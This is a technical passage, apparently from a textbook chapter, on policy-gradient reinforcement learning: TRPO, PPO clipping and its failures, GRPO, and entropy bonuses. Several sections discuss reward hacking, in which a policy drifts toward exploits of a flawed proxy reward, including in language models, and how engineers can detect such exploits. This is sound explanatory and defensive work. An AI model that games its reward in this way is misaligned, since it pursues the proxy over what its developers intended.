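The fraction is the probability ratio, which reweights the old data. If the new policy would choose an action twice as often, that action's advantage counts double. The constraint caps the average KL divergence over the visited states, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. Schulman and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ in all their experiments, about 400 times the largest step that the theory could cover. An average also allows large changes in individual states. In a batch of 1,000 states, the policy could move by 10 nats in one state and stay within the limit if it didn't change in the others.

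Each update has three parts:

1. TRPO computes the gradient and rescales it by the curvature of the KL divergence, so that it moves less along directions in which the policy is sensitive. An iterative solver does this without ever building the full curvature matrix.
2. It calculates how far it can go in that direction before the KL divergence reaches $\delta$, using a quadratic approximation.
3. It checks the actual surrogate and the actual KL divergence at that point, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the limit holds.

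Without the last check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that wrecked performance. On simulated swimming, hopping and walking tasks, with five runs per method, TRPO found the best solutions. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient in the same way but uses a fixed step coefficient, never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of several coefficients.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave the average-KL version some theoretical support by bounding how much performance one step can lose. The bound depends on $\delta$, and a step can still lower performance by up to that amount.

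### PPO

TRPO is awkward to implement. It needs the curvature calculation at every update, and it doesn't work with dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) or with an actor and critic that share layers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle. Write $r_t$ for the probability ratio at step $t$. PPO maximises

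$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Bigl(\min\bigl(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The first term, $r_tA_t$, is TRPO's surrogate. The second replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range, so it is flat beyond the limits and has no gradient there. The minimum picks the more pessimistic of the two. With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, each sampled action falls into one of four cases:

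| Advantage | Ratio so far | Effect of this sample's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the gradient disappears only when the policy has already moved the action's probability far enough in the desired direction. If a good action has become less likely by accident and its ratio is 0.5, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the sample still pushes the probability back up. Without the minimum, there would be no gradient to correct this mistake.

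The clipping limit is relative to the action's old probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action at 0.20 stops being pushed up at 0.24, and one at 0.01 stops at 0.012. If there are only two actions, those changes amount to KL divergences of 0.0046 and 0.00018 nats, so the same $\epsilon$ allows about 25 times less divergence for the rare action. Clipping never stops the upward push on an action whose old probability is above 0.83, because its new probability would have to exceed 1 to reach the limit. Such an action can go from 0.90 to 0.999, a change of 0.37 nats, without any of its samples being clipped.

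Clipping matters because PPO reuses each batch. A common setup for simulated robots collects 2,048 environment steps, divides them into minibatches of 64 and passes over them ten times, which makes 320 gradient steps. All ratios equal 1 at the first gradient step, so clipping has no effect there. It can take effect in later steps, as the policy changes and the ratios move away from 1.

The PPO paper tested this on seven simulated robots, with three seeds each and a million steps per run. A score of 0 is no better than a random policy's score, and 1 is the best result on that task.

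| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clip at 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip at 0.1 | 0.76 |
| KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient (best of three settings) | 0.74 |
| KL penalty with a fixed coefficient (best of four settings) | 0.72 |
| Clip at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| None | −0.39 |

The adaptive penalty doubles its coefficient when an update exceeds a target KL divergence by more than half, and halves it when the update falls well short. The average in the last row is negative because of one task, a running robot called Half Cheetah, where the policy trained without a limit ended up much worse than random. The differences among the versions with limits are small given three seeds, so the experiment mainly shows that some limit is necessary at these settings.

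### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for training language models on mathematics. Here the state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). PPO would need a critic about as large as the language model, and that critic would be hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

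GRPO drops the critic and compares answers with each other. It samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its tokens have an advantage of +1.73 and the tokens of the other three have −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that question provide no training signal. The objective also applies PPO's clip to each token and penalizes drift from a reference model.

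Clipping had little effect in the original experiment because *DeepSeekMath* made a single update on each batch, when every ratio still equaled 1. Updates must have stayed small mainly because of the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the reference penalty. Later versions often change the clip or the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) uses separate upper and lower clipping limits and omits the reference penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits the penalty.

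Clipping each token does little to limit how much the probability of the whole answer changes. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 5% more likely, well within the limit of 20%, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely.

### Why clipping is not a hard bound

PPO's clip removes the incentive to move the policy past the limit, but the objective doesn't prevent it. A single gradient step can move a sample's ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. The sample's gradient is then zero, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back, while updates from other samples change the same network and can push the ratio further.

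Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured this on a simulated humanoid in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The largest ratio in a batch regularly exceeded the clipping limit, and a few actions moved much further than the limit. But the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed about as low as TRPO's, at least with well-tuned settings.

The number of passes over each batch strongly affects whether PPO stays within its ratio limit. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that PPO consistently broke the limit with ten passes but stayed within it with one, as did a plain policy gradient without clipping. An engineer who sees ratios far outside the range can therefore try fewer passes before changing $\epsilon$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that PPO does not make an update mathematically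 safe and treats KL divergence as something to track during training.

Some newer methods replace the clip. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a quadratic penalty on the ratio. This penalty still has a gradient beyond the limit, so it pulls an overshooting policy back. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same penalty to language models, and cites instabilities that appeared as researchers scaled up training with clipping.

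### How much of PPO's stability comes from implementation details

Engstrom and colleagues also found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalises the observations, starts the networks from specially scaled weights, and may lower the learning rate during training. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, as well as a version of PPO with the additions but no clipping. Each figure below is the average final reward of at least 80 agents.

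| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Without the implementation details, PPO and TRPO performed similarly, with TRPO slightly ahead on Walker. Adding the details improved both algorithms on every task. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from implementation details other than clipping. In a more complete test of four details on Walker and Humanoid, reward scaling, weight initialization and learning rate decay all mattered.

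The results for PPO without clipping are harder to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that it often matches standard PPO. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, where the confidence intervals overlap, but standard PPO was clearly better on Walker. It is also unclear how these results fit with the score of −0.39 in the original PPO paper.

Learning rates may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. The original test changed only the objective and kept the learning rate fixed. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each version, and the ones they chose for the unclipped version were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. A low learning rate also limits the step size, though crudely. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because PPO can do without the clip if something else keeps the updates small. In practice, the clip may be useful because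 it lets an engineer use a higher learning rate and several passes without careful tuning.

The implementation details also affected how far each update moved the policy. On the humanoid task, the KL divergence per update kept rising when PPO ran without them, but peaked halfway through training and then fell when they were included. Final reward after a short run is a poor measure of stability, though, and the study didn't measure how often each version collapsed. Someone who reimplements PPO from its equations alone should expect lower returns and can't assume the clip will keep a long run stable.

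### Collapse in long PPO runs

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied one way PPO can collapse despite clipping. They trained it on six Atari games and on the Ant, Half Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Runs lasted 100 million frames on Atari and 5 million on MuJoCo, with five seeds for each configuration. They used standard networks and kept most settings standard.

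The main variable was the number of epochs, or passes over each batch, which was 4, 6 or 8 on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo. More epochs fit the network more closely to recent data, which changes when the policy changes. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. More epochs made the collapse come sooner, but PPO also collapsed with the standard 4 epochs on the games Phoenix and Name This Game when training went on long enough.

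#### What happens inside the network

The group tracked the last hidden layer of the policy network. Its outputs, called features, are the network's summary of a state, and the final layer turns them into action probabilities. Three measurements describe how healthy the features are:

- **Feature rank** is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features across a batch. A low rank means that the network describes many different states in nearly the same way.
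- **Dead neurons** are neurons that no longer respond to the input. With the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero, a neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every state in the batch.
- **Capacity loss** shows how well the network can still learn. The researchers take a saved copy of it, train it for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network, and measure the remaining error.

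In every task, the inputs to the neurons in this layer grew steadily larger during training. Feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games. Each of the four robots was trained with two activation functions, and the rank declined in seven of those eight combinations. In the worst runs, nearly all of the layer's 512 neurons died. The final layer then received zeros, so its bias terms alone determined the action probabilities. These were the same in every state, and the policy chose almost at random.

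The collapsed policy on Atari had spread-out action probabilities, unlike a policy that has settled too early, so someone looking only at an entropy curve could miss the collapse. In Phoenix, the critic didn't cause the failure, since its feature rank was still high when the policy failed. Capacity loss rose sharply around the collapse, which explains why further training didn't help. The policy's random actions still produced varied data, but the network could no longer learn enough from it to recover.

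#### Why the clip doesn't prevent it

Probability ratios went far beyond the clipping limits around the time of the collapse. The size of these violations showed no clear relation to feature quality while the features were healthy, but the violations grew much larger once the features became very poor.

Moalla and colleagues explain this with two states, $x$ and $y$, and a network that has only one live feature $\phi$. The probability of action $a_1$ then depends on a single adjustable number $u$, the difference between the weights for the two actions:

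$$\pi(a_1|s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\,\phi(s)}}$$

Let $\phi(x)=1$ and $\phi(y)=3$, and start from $u=0$, so that $a_1$ has probability 0.5 in both states. Suppose $a_1$ has a positive advantage in both. With a limit of 0.2, its probability should stop at 0.6.

The ratio in state $y$ reaches the clipping limit first, at $u=0.135$, and samples from $y$ stop raising $u$. But the probability of $a_1$ in state $x$ is only 0.53 at that point, so samples from $x$ keep raising $u$ until it reaches 0.405, where the probability in $x$ is 0.6. By then the probability of $a_1$ in $y$ is 0.77. The ratio there is 1.54, far beyond the limit, even though PPO clipped every sample from $y$ correctly.

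If the two features have opposite signs, an update for $x$ instead lowers the probability of $a_1$ in $y$, although the data favour $a_1$ in both states. The clip relies on an update for one state having little effect on others, which is roughly true when a network has many independent features. As the rank falls, the states increasingly share the same few weights, and limiting each state's own gradient no longer limits how much the policy changes in that state. Larger uncontrolled changes can damage the features further.

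#### Penalising changes in the features

The group's remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), extends the step limit to the inside of the network. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L^{PFO}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_t\bigl\|\phi_\theta(s_t)-\phi_{old}(s_t)\bigr\|^2\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the last hidden layer's values before the activation function. PFO uses these because a dead ReLU neuron passes no gradient back, so a penalty on its output couldn't revive it. A second version also covers the earlier layers.

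On Phoenix and Name This Game, PFO raised the feature rank, reduced the number of dead neurons and brought the ratios closer to the limits. None of the 15 runs per game collapsed any more. The result is more convincing because the penalty's strength wasn't tuned beyond choosing a power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the PPO objective.

They tried two other remedies. Letting the actor and critic share all but their last layers helped on these two games, where rewards are frequent. But on Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features collapsed, causing the policy to collapse too. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, the group hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there as well. The second remedy changed how Adam, the usual optimiser, uses earlier gradients in new updates. This improved the features on Atari but didn't reliably prevent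 the collapse.

#### How far the result extends

The networks were small and had no normalization layers, weight decay or memory, so the results may not carry over to larger modern networks, including language models. The learning rate also stayed constant. Engstrom and colleagues list a falling learning rate among the details that help PPO, and using one might have delayed some of the collapses. The two-state example proves that the clip can fail in this way, and the measurements fit the explanation, but the evidence links poor features to broken limits only around the collapse. The researchers tested remedies only where the collapse was most severe.

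Tightening the clip is not a dependable fix, because a smaller $\epsilon$ didn't consistently delay the collapse in experiments by Moalla and colleagues. For a long run, it makes more sense to log the feature rank and the number of dead neurons, and to reduce the number of epochs or add a penalty such as PFO if the rank falls or more neurons die.

### What a step limit cannot do

Even a step limit that holds perfectly at every update doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. Take a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and allow each update to move it by $\delta$ nats. By the formula for Gaussians, one update can shift the mean by $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. If $n$ updates all shift it in the same direction, the distances add up and the divergence from the start is

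$$D_{KL}=\frac{\bigl(n\,\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}=n^2\delta$$

With $\delta=0.01$, one update moves the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations, and the policy's KL divergence from the original policy is 100 nats. The policy now routinely takes actions that the original policy would practically never take. Yet the logged divergence is 0.01 nats at every update, which adds up to only 1 nat.

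A hundred steps in unrelated directions would largely cancel out and leave the policy about 1 nat from the start. Real training falls somewhere in between, but a reward that consistently favours one change makes the steps point in more similar directions. TRPO's walking and hopping experiments used 200 updates at this limit, which would allow up to 400 nats at a fixed standard deviation. The changes allowed by PPO's clip also compound, so an action with probability 0.01 that gains the full 20% at each update passes 0.5 after 22 updates.

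A step limit therefore controls how fast the policy can reach an exploit but does little to stop it from getting there. PFO has the same limitation, because it compares the policy's features with those of the previous policy. Even TRPO's guarantee applies to the reward the agent receives, so with a flawed proxy it would guarantee steady progress towards the wrong behaviour.

Small steps do give the engineer time to notice an exploit. In the Gaussian example, ten updates can move the policy by at most 1 nat, so an engineer who measures the true return every ten updates has a chance to catch an exploit while it is still developing. With no limit, the policy could go from acceptable behaviour to a full exploit between two checks.

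## Keeping the policy from settling too early

Small steps slow down early settling but don't prevent it, because a policy gradient method samples its data from its own policy, so most of the data concern actions that are already likely. If a few samples of a rare action turn out badly, the policy picks that action even less often, which leaves less data to show that it was good.

### How an early sample can lock in the worse action

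Suppose one action always earns a reward of 2 and another always earns 1. Both start with probability 0.5, and the update has no baseline. Both rewards are positive, so every draw makes the drawn action more likely. If the agent draws the worse action first, it will probably draw it again. The table shows how likely the worse action becomes after several such draws in a row, with a step size of 0.5.

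| Draws of the worse action in a row | Its probability, plain gradient | Its probability, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.997 |

If the probabilities stayed fixed at 0.5, the chance of drawing the worse action ten times in a row would be about 0.1%. The chance is 7% with plain gradient updates and 24% with natural gradient updates.

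With the plain gradient, steps get smaller as an action becomes more likely, so after $n$ such draws the better action still has a probability of about $1/n$. The agent will therefore draw it eventually, though perhaps after a very long time. The natural gradient divides each step by the action's probability, so every draw widens the gap between the scores by at least 0.5. The better action's probability then shrinks exponentially, and almost none of the runs that start with ten bad draws ever try it.

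In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung and colleagues ran an equivalent form of this problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. They made 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The natural gradient settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs as the step size increased.

### What a baseline changes

A baseline of 1.5 would solve the problem, because both draws would push the policy the right way. Chung and colleagues proved that, with three actions, the natural gradient always finds the best action if the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that the natural gradient's variance is unbounded with or without a value baseline, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps.

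The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps. Chung and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. They averaged 50 runs for each baseline and used exact action values, so critic errors could not affect the results. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more varied and the agent earned more reward, but it hadn't fully converged on the best route by the end of the runs.

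Another fix is to collect data with a different policy from the one being trained. If the agent chooses between two actions at random 10% of the time, each action has at least a 5% chance of being sampled. The learner reweights the samples to correct for the difference between the policies. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient then converges on the best action with any bounded baseline. The random share can shrink during training if it does so slowly enough.

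Engineers don't know the best and second-best rewards in advance, and the usual baseline, the policy's average return, only partly solves the problem. Once the policy almost always picks a mediocre action, the average return nearly equals that action's reward. The action's advantage is then close to zero, so updates do little to move the policy away from it.

### Mediocre outputs that attract probability

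A policy can get stuck this way even without bad luck in sampling. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that knows the exact gradient, so every possible output (a complete answer to a prompt) contributes to every update.

One of their experiments has five outputs. The best gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8, and three bad ones get −1. The mediocre output starts with probability 0.5 and the best with 0.05, and the bad ones share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is zero, so each output's advantage equals its reward. The softmax update changes each score in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage, which is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ for the mediocre output and $0.05\times1=0.05$ for the best. The mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast, and the best output loses probability even though its score also rises.

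Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, the best output's advantage is only 0.2, and its tiny probability $p$ scales down its progress. If we ignore the bad outputs, the policy takes about $2.5/p$ units of training time (the learning rate times the number of updates) to shift to the best output. At $p=0.001$ and the learning rate of 0.1, that is 25,000 updates.

Suppose a faulty proxy also gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, so the mediocre output has an advantage of −0.1 and the best one has an advantage of 1.9. Probability then moves directly to the best output. In the experiments, the policy learned faster with this wrong reward than with the correct one, and the gap grew as the best output's initial probability fell. Repeating the experiment with sampled gradients gave similar results.

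The main theorem generalises this. If the best output starts with probability $p_0$, training on the correct reward takes time at least on the order of $p_0^{-14/13}$, while training on the faulty reward takes at most on the order of $p_0^{-1}$. The difference grows without limit as $p_0$ shrinks, so a mediocre output can stall learning for arbitrarily long.

In relative terms, the proven advantage grows slowly. The ratio between the two bounds scales as $p_0^{-1/13}$, so $p_0$ must be $10^{13}$ times smaller to make the ratio ten times larger. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. With the rewards above, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The experiments still showed the stall when the best output started at 5% to 15%, which suggests that the stall doesn't depend on these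 conditions.

The theory covers a single input and a linear softmax policy, which computes each output's score from a fixed list of features. The main theorem also assumes that outputs share no features. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, raising one's score lowers the other's, so the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre output can help the policy reach the best one, and rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary.

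### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

Shang and colleagues use these results to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets more than the best output | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output that starts out likelier than the best gets a mediocre reward | Harmful, because learning can stall there |
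| An output gets a wrong reward below the initial average | Usually benign, because the output attracts no probability |
| An output that starts out very unlikely gets a wrong reward | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre output that starts out likelier than the best gets a low reward | Beneficial, because it removes a place to stall |

A reward error that scores the best output below the initial average reward is harmful, because training then doesn't reinforce that output.

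The result on unlikely outputs matters most for reward hacking, because many exploits are things that the initial policy almost never does. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of outputs with wrong rewards, $\Delta$ the largest error, $B$ the length of the longest feature vector and $\pi_0$ the initial policy. Training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within $\epsilon$ of each other (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs) up to time $T$ if

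$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})\ \le\ \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

For $B=1$, errors of up to 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound requires the initial probability of faulty outputs to be below about 2 in a million for $T=1$, and below 1 in 10 billion for $T=2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $T=2$ is only 20 updates. The bound may be very conservative, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a long run. An exploit with the highest proxy reward always has a positive advantage, so its score keeps rising, even if slowly.

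### The same errors in language models

To test whether the theory helps in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually trained on human preferences. They used another reward model, kept out of training, as a proxy for the true reward. They ran each combination three times.

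Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, or how often it scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues tried a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores every worse answer below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

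Results with one small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, depended heavily on the starting policy. The model ranked 82.8% of answers correctly, placing sixth of the 13. The table compares it with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest accuracy at 77.8%.

| Starting model | Change in true reward, internlm2 | Change in true reward, RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.33 |
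| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | +2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | +0.40 |

Internlm2 gave OLMo the largest gain of the 13 reward models, by a narrow margin. But after the small Llama model was trained with it, a GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. The lenient accuracy measure gave little indication of this failure, since it still ranked internlm2 around eighth for that model.

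In the other experiment, Shang and colleagues tested whether to give credit for partly correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each added two formatting instructions, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the answer followed both.

When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could leave the model following only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards usually worked well.

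On some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both with partial credit, but the all-or-nothing reward failed. This happens because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. With 96 answers per prompt, as in this experiment, a fully correct answer appears in 62% of groups if its probability is 0.01, but in only 9% if its probability is 0.001. Removing partial credit is worth trying when the policy stalls on partial answers but already produces some complete ones. For a policy that produces almost none, Shang and colleagues point to work that started with partial credit and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward.

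### The entropy bonus

The traditional remedy for early settling leaves the task reward alone and pays the policy for staying varied. The entropy of a policy in a state is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.69 nats. A 90/10 split has 0.33 and a 99/1 split has 0.06. The learner maximises expected return plus $\beta H$, where the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much a nat is worth in reward. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

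$$\pi(a)\propto e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0.8, a coefficient of 0.1 gives the better action a probability of 0.88. A coefficient of 1 gives it only 0.55, while 0.01 makes it practically certain.

A small bonus is better at keeping a policy from getting stuck than at freeing one that already is. In the earlier example, the policy is stuck on the mediocre output and gives the best output a probability of 0.001. At $\beta=0.01$, the bonus adds only about a third to the reward's upward push on the best output. Both pushes shrink as that output becomes less likely, so the bonus has to act before the alternatives become rare.

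Starting with a high entropy coefficient and lowering it during training lets the agent explore early and become precise later. Lowering it too soon brings back the risk that the policy settles early. SAC implementations often adjust the coefficient automatically to hold the entropy near a target. The engineer then has to choose the target, which determines how much randomness remains at the end.

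In a language model, the entropy bonus can also reward nonsense. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows up to 11.9 nats of entropy at each position, where most of those tokens would be wrong. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively. It reports that words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to appear where the model is less certain. Its method adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage but passes no gradient through that term. Tokens chosen under uncertainty therefore get a larger advantage, but the term doesn't directly push the model to become more uncertain.

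### Asymmetric clipping

PPO's clip can contribute to early settling because its upper limit is tight for rare actions and has no effect on common ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that entropy fell quickly when a language model was trained with GRPO, and that the answers within some groups became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

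Their remedy, Clip-Higher, gives the two sides separate limits:

$$\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\ 1-\epsilon_{low},\ 1+\epsilon_{high}),\qquad \epsilon_{low}=0.2,\quad \epsilon_{high}=0.28$$

A token with probability 0.01 can now pass 0.5 in as few as 16 rounds of updates, down from 22. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

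Entropy rose clearly after this change, but the evidence that it improved performance is weaker. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model, adding one technique at a time, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 36% when training also excluded answers cut off at the length limit. Adding Clip-Higher raised the score to 38%, a gain of less than one problem on average. The full method reached 50%, and the largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

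*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also adopted the separate limits and reports that they helped retain entropy. The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the general rule, which is consistent with relaxing only the upper limit, as *DAPO* does. Asymmetric clipping allows more exploration, but it limits update size less strictly than the standard clip.

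### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

Cui and colleagues measured how entropy and performance change together in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no reference penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Their summary in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of a training library, gives the fitted curve:

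$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $R$ is the test score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score's maximum is $b-a$, reached when entropy is zero. The formula also implies that the same drop in entropy raises the score more when entropy is higher. A drop from 1 nat to 0.5 raises the score by $1.07a$, and a drop from 0.5 to zero raises it by $0.65a$.

The mechanism follows from the softmax update. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the approximate change in entropy for one step:

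$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\bigr)$$

If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the likely action earns a reward of 1 while the rare one earns 0, entropy falls by $0.036\eta$. If the rewards are swapped, entropy rises by the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive during training, which explains the steady decline in entropy. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the covariance.

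This suggests restricting only those tokens. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which clips the updates of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to them. The scores below come from verl, with averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
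| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high, and KL-Cov ended with a better score. On a single fitted curve, more entropy always means a lower score, so changing the algorithm evidently changes the curve's constants. The comparison comes from the developers of both new methods, so independent runs would make it more convincing. Clip-Higher greatly improved the larger model's score on AIME 2024 but lowered the smaller model's from 21.2 to 18.1.

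Later work gives a mixed picture of entropy as a target. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe loss of entropy were also worse calibrated, so their confidence matched their accuracy less well. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes low-entropy runs in which the model was usefully sharpening its answers. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up while accuracy fluctuated. A run with Clip-Cov improved early but later collapsed to very short answers. High entropy can also accompany a policy collapse, as in the Atari runs by Moalla and colleagues. An entropy curve is therefore hard to interpret without a test score.

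### What extra entropy costs

A permanent entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming fully deterministic, so, as Chung and colleagues point out, it also prevents full convergence on the best policy. For a robot, this means a loss of precision. Suppose an arm loses one point of reward per square centimetre of positioning error, and its policy draws positions from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the target. The average penalty is $\sigma^2$ and the entropy is $\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so the learner maximises

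$$-\sigma^2+\beta\log\sigma,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\beta/2}$$

A bonus coefficient of 0.5 leaves a spread of 0.5 centimetres. Reducing the spread tenfold, to 0.05 centimetres, requires a coefficient a hundred times smaller, 0.005. Engineers can also remove the randomness after training by using the mean action. That restores precision, but the policy may have learned needlessly cautious movements to allow for its own noise.

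The entropy bonus also does not correct a wrong reward. If the intended behaviour earns a proxy reward of 1 and an exploit earns 2, then at $\beta=0.1$ the best policy chooses the exploit 99.995% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the policy is too random for most tasks, and it still chooses the exploit 73% of the time.

More exploration can also lead the agent to the exploit sooner. If an exploration bonus raises the exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the reward raises its score about 1,000 times as fast, and the protection that Shang and colleagues proved for unlikely outputs no longer applies. It makes sense to test the reward before adding the bonus.

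## Checking the reward for exploits before training

An exploit that the initial policy almost never tries can stay hidden for hundreds of updates. During that time the proxy and true returns may rise together, so a good start to a run is weak evidence that the reward is sound. A few tests that take little compute can find many flaws before the main run.

### Why proxy return can rise while true return falls

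The example below has a single decision with three actions. The rewards are invented, and the figures are calculated from the exact softmax update, not measured in an experiment.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Exploit | 2 | −1 | 0.01 |

The policy starts with a proxy return of 0.12 and a true return of 0.09. Each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its proxy advantage, which gives +0.088 for the job, −0.107 for idling and +0.019 for the exploit. These three numbers are the gradient of proxy return. If $t$ is training time, the two returns change at the rates

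$$\frac{dJ_R}{dt}=\|\nabla J_R\|^2,\qquad \frac{dJ_{R^*}}{dt}=\nabla J_R\cdot\nabla J_{R^*}$$

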